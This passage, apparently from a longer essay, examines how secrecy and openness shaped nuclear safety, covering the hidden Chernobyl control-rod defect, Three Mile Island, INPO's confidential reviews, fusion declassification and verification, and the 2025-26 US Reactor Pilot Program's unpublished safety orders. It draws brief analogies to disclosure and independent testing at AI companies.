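None of this changed the rods or the operating rules at Chernobyl. A Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg concluded in 1991, in findings the IAEA reprinted, that the Kurchatov proposals might have prevented the accident. The commission had a lower opinion of NIKIET's temporary limit, which could have left the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

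The letter's mailing list included the directors of Chernobyl and several other plants. Chernobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, confirms that managers of every RBMK plant knew the results of the discussion, but the designers did not inform operating staff.

### A rule without its reason

The operators had a rule that could have protected them, a minimum for the *operating reactivity margin*. This was roughly the number of control rods in the core, with partly inserted rods counted as fractions. In a simplified case, 16 rods inserted halfway would count as 8. The margin was normally at least 26 to 30 rods. Below 26, the chief engineer had to approve continued operation, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately.

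Officials had added this rule after the Leningrad accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that operators thought its purpose was to keep enough rods in the core to spread the power evenly. This was a valid reason, since one part of a core almost 12 metres wide could run much hotter than another. But nobody had told them that the number of rods also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

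According to calculations made after the accident, a scram with a margin of 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly. With 15 rods, its effect over the first six seconds was less than 1β. With 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. An operator who found a margin of 7 and pressed the shutdown button, as the rule required, could therefore have caused the accident the rule was meant to prevent.

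The margin was also hard to monitor. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. The operating procedures did not list the margin among the important quantities to control, and one design document allowed operation with as few as 10 rods. Shteynberg's commission thought that operators who understood the danger might have refused to take responsibility for a job that an automatic safety system should have done.

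### The night of 26 April 1986

The test was meant to improve safety. If the station lost outside power, its diesel generators would take time to start, and engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning could power the cooling pumps in the meantime. They planned to run the test while shutting unit 4 down for maintenance.

- **14:00, 25 April.** With the reactor at half power, the Kiev grid controller asked the plant to postpone the test and keep supplying electricity. The delay lasted nine hours.
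- **00:28, 26 April.** As an operator switched between control systems, the reactor's heat output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reduction in power, made it harder to recover.
- **About 01:00.** The operators had pulled out more rods and steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power. The plan called for 700, but Dyatlov decided that 200 was enough.
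- **01:22:30.** A computer recorded the state of the reactor. Engineers who analysed the recording after the accident found a margin of 8 rods. Nobody in the control room had that figure.
- **01:23:04.** The operators cut off steam to the turbine and the test began. For about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected limits.
- **01:23:40.** An operator pressed the shutdown button.
- **01:23:43.** Alarms showed that the power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts.
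- **01:23:49.** An alarm indicated a burst fuel channel. The rods had jammed partway down, and the reactor was destroying itself.

Dyatlov recalled that the control room was quiet when the shift foreman gave the order to press the scram button, as planned for the test. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the operator pressed it when he did, but found no sign that power had already begun to rise uncontrollably. By then the top and bottom of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors, and nearly all the control rods were withdrawn. The scram sped up the reaction at the bottom, and steam spread the surge through the rest of the core.

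### How the blame moved

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists told experts from other countries that an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators had caused the accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, found this plausible and largely repeated it in its September report, INSAG-1. Six years later, in INSAG-7, the group changed its mind about much of what the operators had done.

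| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| **Running below 700 megawatts** | Rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| **Switching off the emergency cooling system** | A violation | Permissible with approval, and it did not affect the accident |
| **Blocking an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines** | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
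| **Having too few rods in the core** | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know its main danger |
| **Rods that could raise the power** | The Soviet delegation had not revealed this | Probably a decisive factor |

Analysts outside the Soviet Union helped to uncover the defect. Working with the data from Vienna, they struggled to reproduce the surge with steam alone, and some suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The outside analysts had no access to an RBMK, but even partial data let them test the official explanation and find it incomplete.

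Some Soviet officials had known much sooner. V. P. Volkov led a group working on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, he sent his director a message blaming the rods and the steam effect, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. A government commission also criticised the ministries and the regulator that month, but officials published only its findings against the plant's managers. At two meetings in June, senior scientists and officials blamed the accident entirely on the staff.

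Valery Legasov, who led the delegation to Vienna, reportedly told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that October, "I did not lie in Vienna; but I did not tell the whole truth."

INSAG-7 still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and for leaving the control rods where a fast shutdown would have been difficult even with a sound design. But it found failings at every level, from the designers to the regulator, and gave the design much more of the blame. It also cautioned that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge.

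### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov thought INSAG-7 was still too hard on the operators. He had good reason to want the blame placed elsewhere, because he had written the test plan, supervised the test, and spent almost four years in prison for his part in the accident. He had also received a large dose of radiation that night.

In a second article in Nuclear Engineering International, he complained that INSAG had revived a discredited theory that the cooling pumps had failed. The instruments showed them working until the surge. He also said that 700 megawatts had no special significance for safety. He had chosen it because he originally expected to test some steam valves that needed more power. He thought the turbine test was irrelevant, because the reactor would still have exploded if the operators had cancelled the test and pressed the button.

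Shteynberg's commission supported Dyatlov on several of these points. It found no evidence that the pumps had failed and no rule against running at 200 megawatts. Dyatlov also had a fair complaint about INSAG's advisers. They included Cherkashov, who had signed the 1984 letter about the rods.

Dyatlov's claim that the design was the "sole reason" for the accident goes too far. The operators broke the rule on the minimum number of rods, even if they could not easily tell that they had, and Dyatlov chose to continue after an unplanned collapse in power. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, but wanted further calculations. Dyatlov also changed his account of the margin, questioning in his first article whether it had definitely been below 15 rods but accepting the figure of 8 in his second. Still, he was right that a reactor should survive such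 operator mistakes.

### Did secrecy cause the accident?

The physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson, in *Chernobyl*, call the accident an inevitable result of secrecy. They argue that people usually learn from others' mistakes as well as their own, but Soviet operators could not learn from accidents they had never heard of. Dyatlov testified that he had not known about earlier accidents at RBMK reactors.

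This argument is convincing about the operators. A single page explaining why they must never withdraw nearly all the rods might have prevented the explosion at almost no cost. The argument does not explain why the designers, who knew about the defect, did not fix it.

Their delay was partly due to money and the demand for electricity. To save money, the designers left fuel in the reactor longer, which strengthened the steam effect. They also planned to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, because a sudden shutdown would disturb the grid. According to Chernobyl NPP, the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on establishing that its nuclear plants were safe.

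Regulation was also weak. Soviet rules required designers to list every way a reactor broke the safety standards. The designers of Chernobyl's unit 4 listed none, and the regulators approved their report. Shteynberg's commission later found many violations. Until 1984 the main nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Even an inspector who knew about the rods would have had little power to make the designers replace them.

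Secrecy helped these other failures persist. No newspaper, court or independent scientist could ask why the recommendations of 1976 had not been carried out, so the designers faced no consequences for the delay. The defect could have been repaired earlier. After the explosion, the designers announced the main repairs in less than a month and a half. They raised the minimum margin to 30 rods and stopped operators from withdrawing most rods completely. Later they replaced the rods and added a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds.

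The evidence that secrecy did harm after the explosion is more direct. In early May 1986, people in south-eastern Belarus urged parents not to give children milk, which can carry radioactive iodine. Officials stopped these warnings because they feared panic. The authorities also forbade doctors in Ukraine and Belarus to mention radiation in their diagnoses. They kept the Soviet report to the Vienna meeting secret at home, so foreign experts could read more about the accident than the people who lived near it.

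### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In the United States, a warning also failed to reach the operators of Three Mile Island, although no law made it secret. The warning followed an incident on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed another valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and nobody was hurt.

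In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel. He proposed clearer instructions for operators, but another department worried that they might cause a different problem, and the question went unanswered for more than a year. James Creswell, a government inspector, also pressed for action on Davis-Besse, and two of the country's nuclear regulators met him days before the next accident.

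Three Mile Island's reactor was at nearly full power when its own valve stuck open on 28 March 1979. The operators made the same mistake, and this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but the building contained most of the radioactive material.

Before their accidents, neither country had a reliable way to get a warning from engineers to operators. Openness in the United States gave outsiders the right to ask about Davis-Besse but did not require anyone to answer Dunn's memo.

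The countries differed more in what happened afterwards. American investigators published the story of the lost warning within seven months, while INSAG took six years to correct the Soviet account of Chernobyl. The Soviet Union could also have learned from Three Mile Island, but its nuclear leaders announced that such an accident was "impossible under socialism".

### INPO's confidential reviews

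American electricity companies responded to Three Mile Island with a system that relied partly on secrecy. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams watch operators at work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO also collects reports of faults and warns every plant that might have the same problem, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

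INPO does not publish its reviews. An operator may be more willing to admit a mistake to a colleague from another plant than to a newspaper or a lawyer preparing a lawsuit. Pressure comes from within the industry. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and they know that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. An insurer owned by the companies can also charge more for plants with poor grades.

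In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. INPO had given the commission the reports voluntarily, on condition that they stay confidential, and the judges feared that forced publication would make INPO less willing to share more.

INPO keeps its reviews from the public but, unlike the Soviet authorities, sends them to the people who can correct the faults. The regulator also inspects plants independently and publishes its findings. Some American reactor rules are now being rewritten out of public view, which could weaken this safeguard. Similarly, a short delay in disclosing a breach at an AI company may be reasonable if everyone who must repair the damage already knows about it.

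A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably helped, but the regulator also became stricter and companies gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to confidential reviews.

Peer pressure can also be slow. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the company that ran it did not fix the problems. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a severe private assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

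Confidential reviews also did not prevent another serious failure at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors had missed the damage.

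## Fusion research: declassified and checked across borders

Governments released much of their reactor research in 1955 but held back their work on *fusion*. Reactors split heavy atoms, whereas fusion joins light ones, as in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. Physicists hoped to control the process well enough to run a power station. The usual fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in ordinary water, sometimes mixed with a rarer form called tritium. The nuclei repel each other and fuse in useful numbers only at about 100 million degrees.

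Gas that hot becomes a *plasma*, a mixture of loose nuclei and electrons. It would cool at once if it touched the wall of its container, so researchers try to hold it in place with magnetic fields. Many early machines sent a strong electric current through plasma in a ring-shaped tube. The current produced a magnetic field that squeezed, or "pinched", the plasma away from the walls.

### Why governments kept fusion secret

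Fusion releases neutrons, which can turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, so a working fusion machine might make material for bombs. The British physicist George Paget Thomson suggested this use in a secret patent application in 1947. Hendry and Lawson (1993), in *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960*, trace the first security worries to that suggestion, not to any resemblance between a fusion machine and a hydrogen bomb.

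British university scientists discussed most of their fusion work freely until 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying. After leaving Los Alamos, he had become head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and he knew the whole fusion programme. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, pressed for secrecy. That November, officials and scientists agreed to hide both the prospect of a fusion reactor and Britain's attempt to build one. An internal note warned that others might take advantage of British results.

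The Soviet Union had almost certainly learned of the work from Fuchs already, and American physicists knew about it too. The new rules did more to shut out potential critics in Britain. Thomson had already benefited from criticism. In March 1946 he sent his first design to the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who found within weeks that currents in the plasma would cancel the magnetic field meant to hold it. Thomson changed the design, but many of his later ideas stayed in the secret patent, where outsiders could not examine them. The patent predicted that a machine four metres across would take in 1,900 kilowatts and produce 9,000, but nearly 80 years later no fusion plant sells electricity.

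Two researchers at Thomson's college left fusion because they did not want to do secret work, and their project ended. Thomson also withdrew a paper he had submitted for publication, although Hendry and Lawson think its theory was too simple to have contributed much.

The other two countries were at least as strict. In 1956 TIME's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion* reported that the US Atomic Energy Commission kept the whole subject "rigidly secret". Soviet officials thought fusion so valuable that they effectively withdrew the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg's permit to work on it, although he had helped develop the theory.

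### Kurchatov's lecture

Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, came to Britain in April 1956 with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He lectured on fusion to about 300 physicists at Harwell, showing equations and photographs of Soviet pinch experiments. According to *60 years ago*, a history published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, the physics held no great surprises for the audience. They learned that Soviet scientists had been building much the same machines as the British and Americans and were stuck on much the same problems.

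The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Kurchatov's Soviet team had once detected radiation that they took as a sure sign of fusion, then found that another process had caused it.

Some American officials suspected the lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. In the British Parliament, opposition members asked the government to publish equivalent information. The minister R. A. Butler replied, in Hansard (1956), that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of the release already under way. But Britain and the United States began sharing fusion data with each other that year, and in 1957 Britain published several fusion papers. One of them, by the Harwell physicist John Lawson, set out the conditions a plasma must meet to produce more energy than it consumes.

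Slow progress made the governments more willing to publish. None of them had a machine that came close to making power or plutonium, so they had less to protect, and their scientists expected to save time by comparing failures.

### What ZETA's neutrons showed

In 1957 Harwell started up ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. Its plasmas lasted for thousandths of a second, about a thousand times longer than those in earlier pinch machines. On 30 August, after switching to deuterium, the team began to detect up to a million neutrons in each pulse. They used the light the plasma gave off to estimate its temperature at up to 5 million degrees. Theory predicted roughly the number of neutrons they were seeing at that temperature.

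Rumours reached the newspapers that autumn. Britain and the United States had agreed to publish their results in January 1958, but Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted more time to check them. British newspapers accused the Americans of stalling until they could catch up.

On 24 January Cockcroft faced 400 journalists at Harwell. In his prepared statement, he said that nobody had proved the neutrons came from hot plasma, and that Soviet experiments had produced neutrons in another way. The journalists kept pressing him, and according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*, he finally said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The next day's newspapers announced unlimited fuel. Four days after the press conference, a member of Parliament asked for a plain-language account of the "successful experiment" (Hansard, 1958).

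*Controlled release of thermonuclear energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958) gave other physicists the details to check. The American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out that ZETA could not have heated its plasma to 5 million degrees so quickly. In Moscow, Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion experiments, had the paper translated and dismissed it more crudely.

The physicist Basil Rose settled the question by measuring the neutrons' energies. In a hot plasma, deuterium nuclei move randomly in every direction, so the neutrons they produce should have the same average energy whichever way they leave. If an electric field is driving the nuclei one way, neutrons that leave in that direction have more energy, just as a ball thrown forwards from a moving train travels faster than one thrown backwards. Rose found this imbalance along ZETA's current, and it reversed when the operators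 reversed the current.

Some deuterium nuclei had probably fused, but instabilities in the plasma had created electric fields that drove them into other nuclei. A power station could not work this way, because driving nuclei into a cooler target uses far more energy than the few resulting fusions release. The instabilities also made the plasma lose heat. Harwell withdrew its claim on 16 May, less than four months after announcing it.

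The affair is mixed evidence that fusion research needed openness, although *Sixty years ago* presents it as proof. Rose worked at Harwell, and his detector stood in the same hangar as ZETA, so the laboratory could have made the decisive measurement before calling the journalists. Spitzer and other Americans had visited ZETA under a private agreement between the two governments, and at first they too thought fusion likely. If Harwell had waited for Spitzer's calculations and Rose's measurements, it could have avoided the embarrassment without publishing anything. But publication let critics in several countries examine the claim within weeks, and it made the error very hard to conceal.

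### The release at Geneva

The American and British governments announced on 30 August 1958 that they were declassifying their research on controlled fusion. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, a newspaper report from the time, said the two governments expected this to bring useful electricity closer. At a United Nations conference in Geneva the following month, scientists from 11 countries submitted 109 papers on fusion, including 65 from the Americans, 14 from the Soviets and 9 from the British.

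*Fusion divided* (2024), a history of European collaboration on fusion, calls the contents embarrassing because they showed that many earlier predictions had been wrong. They also showed how much effort secrecy had wasted. *Status of Thermonuclear Research* (Braams, 1974) says it became clear at Geneva that plasma instabilities were among the main obstacles. Laboratories in three countries had been encountering them separately for years.

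The release covered only the four main kinds of magnetic machine. Governments kept other approaches secret for longer, including some closer to the physics of hydrogen bombs. *ITER*, a study of fusion and the spread of nuclear weapons named after the project in France, argues that military and diplomatic interests decided what governments released. It suggests that the Soviet Union wanted everyone to publish because its *tokamak*, a type of ring-shaped machine, was already far ahead. This explanation is doubtful for 1958, because the tokamak's outstanding results came ten years later.

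### A British thermometer in Moscow

Like ZETA, a tokamak drives a current through its plasma, but the magnets around the plasma are much stronger. At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Artsimovich's team reported that the plasma in their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees and kept its heat for more than a hundredth of a second, about ten times longer than in any other fusion machine.

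Many Western scientists did not believe the Soviet team's temperature result, because the team had measured it indirectly and they remembered ZETA. Artsimovich invited the British, who had the best equipment for the job, to measure the plasma themselves. Publishing more of his own data would probably not have convinced critics who distrusted his instruments.

The method uses a laser. Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, had proposed it only six years earlier, and British scientists developed it partly on ZETA. It works like this:

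1. The laser sends light of a single colour through the plasma, and the electrons there scatter a tiny fraction of it.
2. The electrons' motion changes the colour slightly, towards blue or towards red depending on which way they are moving. The pitch of an ambulance siren changes for the same reason as it passes.
3. Electrons move faster in a hotter plasma, so the scattered light spreads over a wider range of colours. If the temperature quadruples, the spread doubles.
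4. The brightness of the scattered light shows how many electrons are in its path.

Five people from Britain's Culham Laboratory went to Moscow in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. They cut windows into the T-3 for the laser and mounted their instruments to protect them from vibrations. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, nerves frayed as technical problems piled up and the Soviet hosts grew impatient. By early August the team had measured 88 pulses.

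Peacock and colleagues (1969), in *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*, reported electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, roughly 1 to 12 million degrees. The electrons in ZETA had reached only about 100,000 degrees. The T-3 results agreed with those of other methods wherever they could be compared directly. The Soviet claim was right, although the T-3 was still far too cool for a power station. The laser also measured the temperature of the electrons, not of the nuclei that have to fuse.

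The check was convincing because the British had built the instruments and had no reason to exaggerate a Soviet machine's performance, though they still depended on their hosts to run the machine. Similarly, in many independent tests of AI models, outsiders supply the test but depend on the developer to run the model.

Princeton decided at once to convert its main machine, a rival design called a stellarator, into a tokamak, and matched the T-3's results six months later. France began building its own tokamak in 1970, and laboratories in Japan and Germany also adopted the design.

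### Why openness worked so well here

The Soviet Union lost most of its lead by sharing its research, but Artsimovich's team won recognition for a result that many foreign experts had thought too good to be true. Soviet scientists could also learn from every tokamak built elsewhere, and no single country gained control of the technology. The rush to tokamaks may also have hurt the field, because laboratories that switched had less money and fewer people for other designs. Research on one of these, the stellarator, later recovered, and a large stellarator in Germany, Wendelstein 7-X, now holds stable plasmas for long periods.

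Fusion research had conditions that favoured openness, which other fields often lack. The original fear was that fusion neutrons would be used to make plutonium, but the machines produced too few neutrons for that, and ordinary reactors already made plutonium well. Nobody could misuse the published papers without first solving a problem that the best laboratories in the world had failed to solve.

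The machines were also hard to copy. ZETA needed a 150-tonne transformer, and a country that wanted a tokamak had to find magnets, power supplies and trained staff. Anyone who built one would also test the original claim.

The balance could shift if fusion succeeds. A fusion power station would produce large numbers of neutrons, and its owner could use them to make plutonium by surrounding the plasma with uranium. Inspectors would then have a reason to look inside the machines. The 1958 declassification is better evidence for publishing the science of a technology that doesn't yet work than for publishing the science of one that does.

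### What private fusion companies disclose

Private companies now do much of the work that governments once kept secret. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, reports that the fusion industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, although nobody has proved the technology at commercial scale. These companies need to convince investors and customers that their machines will work, but they also want to keep competitors from copying the machines.

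Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company that grew out of research at MIT, has published a good deal of its physics. It is building a tokamak called SPARC and plans a power station called ARC. Its researchers and their partners published seven papers on SPARC in 2020 and five peer-reviewed papers on ARC in June 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) said in its announcement that most of the ARC papers' 58 authors came from universities. The researchers calculate that ARC would produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and send 400 megawatts of electricity to the grid. The papers also cover how to remove heat and what to do if the plasma suddenly collapses, and they identify questions that only data from SPARC can answer.

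The company's chief engineer for ARC's design said the papers showed that the plant would work if built as intended. Peer review cannot support a claim that strong, because reviewers can find a mistaken equation or an unrealistic assumption but cannot test a plant that has not been built.

None of the five papers is mainly about how the magnets are made or what the plant costs. Companies have more reason to keep these details secret, along with their control software and suppliers' terms, because a competitor could use them directly. This secrecy does little harm to the science as long as outsiders can still check what the machine does.

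The claims of Helion, a company in Washington state, are harder to judge. In February 2026 it announced that its Polaris prototype had reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium, both firsts for a privately developed machine. POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* gives the company's account. *Helion supera i 150 milioni di gradi* (2026), from the Swiss news site Bluewin, says that independent experts verified the data but does not name them. The outsiders in 1969 signed a paper, described their method and brought their own instruments. Independent instruments matter because an expert who reviews only a company's measurements can spot a bad calculation but may miss a faulty instrument.

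Regulators offer only limited help. Helion needed official permission to use tritium, which is radioactive, but American licences for fusion machines cover radiation safety, not whether a machine can produce useful power. Companies can also ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold trade secrets from the documents it publishes.

Outsiders could check more if companies released raw measurements or let another laboratory bring its own neutron detectors and laser. A company could allow such a visit without explaining how it makes its parts. ZETA is a good reason to check where the neutrons come from as well as how many there are.

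Once a company claims to generate electricity, the claim is easier to test. Suppose a plant sends 50 megawatts to the grid but draws 60 to run its equipment. Its owner could truthfully say that it generates electricity, but the meters would show that it uses more than it makes. Customers can read those meters without knowing any trade secrets, though they may have to wait for a plant to start operating. In February, Helion's chief executive was aiming to supply the grid by 2028, but by September the company was hedging on the date (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*).

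## The US Reactor Pilot Program: safety rules rewritten out of public view

In 2025 the US Department of Energy began to share new safety rules for a group of private fission reactors with the companies that had to follow them, but not with the public. These rules are more basic than the engineering that some private fusion companies keep secret from competitors. The fission companies gained easier access to nuclear technology, but the public could no longer see how the government was regulating it.

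### Two routes to approval

A company that wants to run a commercial reactor in the United States normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To change its regulations, the NRC has to go through *public notice and comment*. It publishes a draft with its reasons, gives the public several weeks to object, and responds to the main objections when it issues the final version. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons.

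The Energy Department approves its own reactors, which it has mostly used for research and weapons work. Some of its rules are federal regulations, which also require public notice and comment. Others are internal directives called *orders*, which officials can change without asking the public, much as an AI company can rewrite its own voluntary safety policy. The department used to post its orders in a public database, and they covered only a handful of reactors, all on government property.

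President Donald Trump changed that on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14301. He instructed the department to create a Reactor Pilot Program in which companies could build and test new designs with its approval (Nuclear News, 2026). He wanted three reactors to reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

The department briefed nuclear executives that June. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), an investigation for the public radio network NPR, reports that officials offered faster approval but no money. The programme would cover reactors outside the national laboratories too, and safety staff, mostly at Idaho National Laboratory, would rewrite the orders for it. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told the executives that he and his colleagues had to stop the government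 from getting in their way.

To meet the deadline, the department had to review the designs, approve them and oversee construction within 13 months. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said that a research reactor usually takes at least two years to build once construction starts.

### What the new orders left out

In January 2026, NPR obtained more than a dozen of the rewritten orders, none of which were public. Officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. They had merged seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order, so the security directives probably account for well over half of the cut pages.

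Page counts are crude evidence, because a short rule can be strict and a long one can be padding. The wording of the orders is more informative:

| | Old orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiation doses** | Operators keep doses below the legal limit whenever they reasonably can | No such duty |
| **Critical safety systems** | A named engineer is responsible for understanding each one | No such role |
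| **Radioactive discharges into public sewers** | "Prohibited", with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| **Water supplies** | Operators protect them with the "best available technology" | No such duty |
| **Radioactive waste** | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order with some lines from the manual |
| **Guards** | Detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and working hours | None of these details |

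The department also reduced the records that operators must keep, and raised the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins.

Removing the requirement for a named engineer could matter most in an unfamiliar design. Before the Three Mile Island accident, Bert Dunn's warning about the relief valve went unanswered between two departments of the same company. When one person is responsible for understanding a system, colleagues with a concern at least know whom to ask. Companies may still appoint such a person, but the orders no longer require it.

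Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, said the new text on security let companies "write their own ticket". He was particularly worried because several of the designs use uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary power stations, which makes it more attractive to thieves.

Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until 2025, and Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, doubted that shorter rules would be easier to follow. Hanson said that detailed instructions had told contractors how to comply. Campbell gave the example of a company that reads only that it "should" avoid discharging into sewers. The company might discharge anyway and violate the Clean Water Act, which Congress has not changed.

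### As low as reasonably achievable

The most disputed deletion was the principle of keeping radiation doses *as low as reasonably achievable*, or ALARA. American radiation protection has had two parts for about 50 years. The first is a yearly dose limit of 5,000 millirem for nuclear workers and 100 for members of the public. A chest X-ray gives about 10. The second is ALARA, the duty to reduce doses further below the limit where practical.

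Suppose a repair would give each of ten workers a dose of 300 millirem, and a temporary lead screen would reduce this to 100. Both doses are far below the limit, so the limit doesn't require their employer to put up the screen. Under ALARA the employer has to put it up, unless the cost or the dose to the people installing it outweighs the 2,000 millirem the workers would avoid in total.

This makes sense if small doses do some harm. Regulators estimate the harm with the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so no dose is completely safe and any reduction lowers the risk. If there were a threshold below which radiation did no harm, people already below it would gain nothing from a further reduction.

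Removing ALARA could save money. Campbell said companies might build reactors with less concrete shielding and let employees work longer shifts. Huff thought the principle was worth reconsidering, since people had often applied it beyond what was reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that lowering doses had cost the industry money but did not think it had been a serious problem.

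Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the end of ALARA, a decades-old safety principle, in a January 2026 memo that cited its cost and the scientific evidence. The orders NPR saw suggest that staff had started removing it the previous August. If so, the department acted months before Wright signed the decision, and outsiders had no way to notice.

### The department's reply

The department told NPR that cutting unnecessary rules would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It said it had shared early copies of the orders with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews, and that it expected to publish the orders later in the year. But the copies NPR obtained were marked "Approved", with no sign that they were drafts. About 40 federal experts, a dozen of them on loan from the NRC, were already using the orders to review 11 designs from 10 companies.

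The department also said that "the ALARA standards have not changed", although it had removed them from the orders. It may have meant that ALARA remained in its formal regulations, which officials can't rewrite with so little public notice.

In late February, the department told NPR that the orders were now on its Idaho office's website. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department was responding to the network's request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. The public could now read the rules but still had no formal chance to object to them.

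A formal consultation would probably have made the July deadline impossible to meet. The NRC received its own instructions on ALARA the day Trump created the pilot programme, and it took more than 13 months to publish a proposal. But the department could have posted each order the day it sent it to the companies, with almost no delay. Huff, who was open to changing ALARA, asked why the public could not see what the companies could.

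Whether the public got advance notice of a change depended on the rule's legal form. That January, the department also wanted to exempt the programme from some worker safety standards, such as those on welding and respirators. Because those standards were in the Code of Federal Regulations, it had to publish its plan first. The public got no advance notice of a change to the rules for guarding uranium.

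Less than a week after NPR's first report, the department also announced a general exemption for advanced reactors from the usual environmental reviews, according to *'Making America Unsafe Again'*, an article from the progressive news site Common Dreams. The department said it would still analyse each reactor, using earlier reviews of similar technology. Lyman replied that the designs had existed mainly on paper, which he saw as a reason for stricter review.

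### Four reactors by July

The programme met its deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 followed on 18 June in a tentlike building in the Utah desert and was soon producing tens of kilowatts of heat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). Deployable Energy's Unity followed at the end of June. Aalo Atomics started its Aalo-X early on 4 July, eight months after breaking ground. The president had asked for three reactors, and the Department of Energy (2026) celebrated having "delivered four".

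Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* (2026) notes that Unity came through a separate department programme. The pilot programme therefore produced its third reactor on the last possible day. Even so, few in the industry had expected anything like this speed.

Reaching criticality shows that the designers arranged the fuel correctly and that the operators can hold the reaction steady. The Antares and Aalo tests ran at "zero power", where the reaction is so weak that it gives off almost no heat.

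That leaves out the main danger, which is that the radioactive products of fission go on heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops. This heat melted half the core at Three Mile Island. Just after shutdown, it is roughly 6 per cent of the power at which a reactor has been running. That is 180 megawatts for a large plant that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, but only 3 kilowatts, about as much as two electric heaters, for a test reactor that was producing 50 kilowatts. A test at such low power can't show how a full-size version would behave if its cooling failed.

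A year without an accident wouldn't prove much either, because serious accidents are supposed to be so rare that no one could estimate their rate from a few reactors. If four reactors ran for a year without one, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below 0.75 accidents per reactor per year. The NRC's benchmark for core damage in a large reactor is one in 10,000 per year. Regulators have to judge risks that small from calculations and tests of the parts, so their judgments depend heavily on the rules they apply.

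### Build, test, learn

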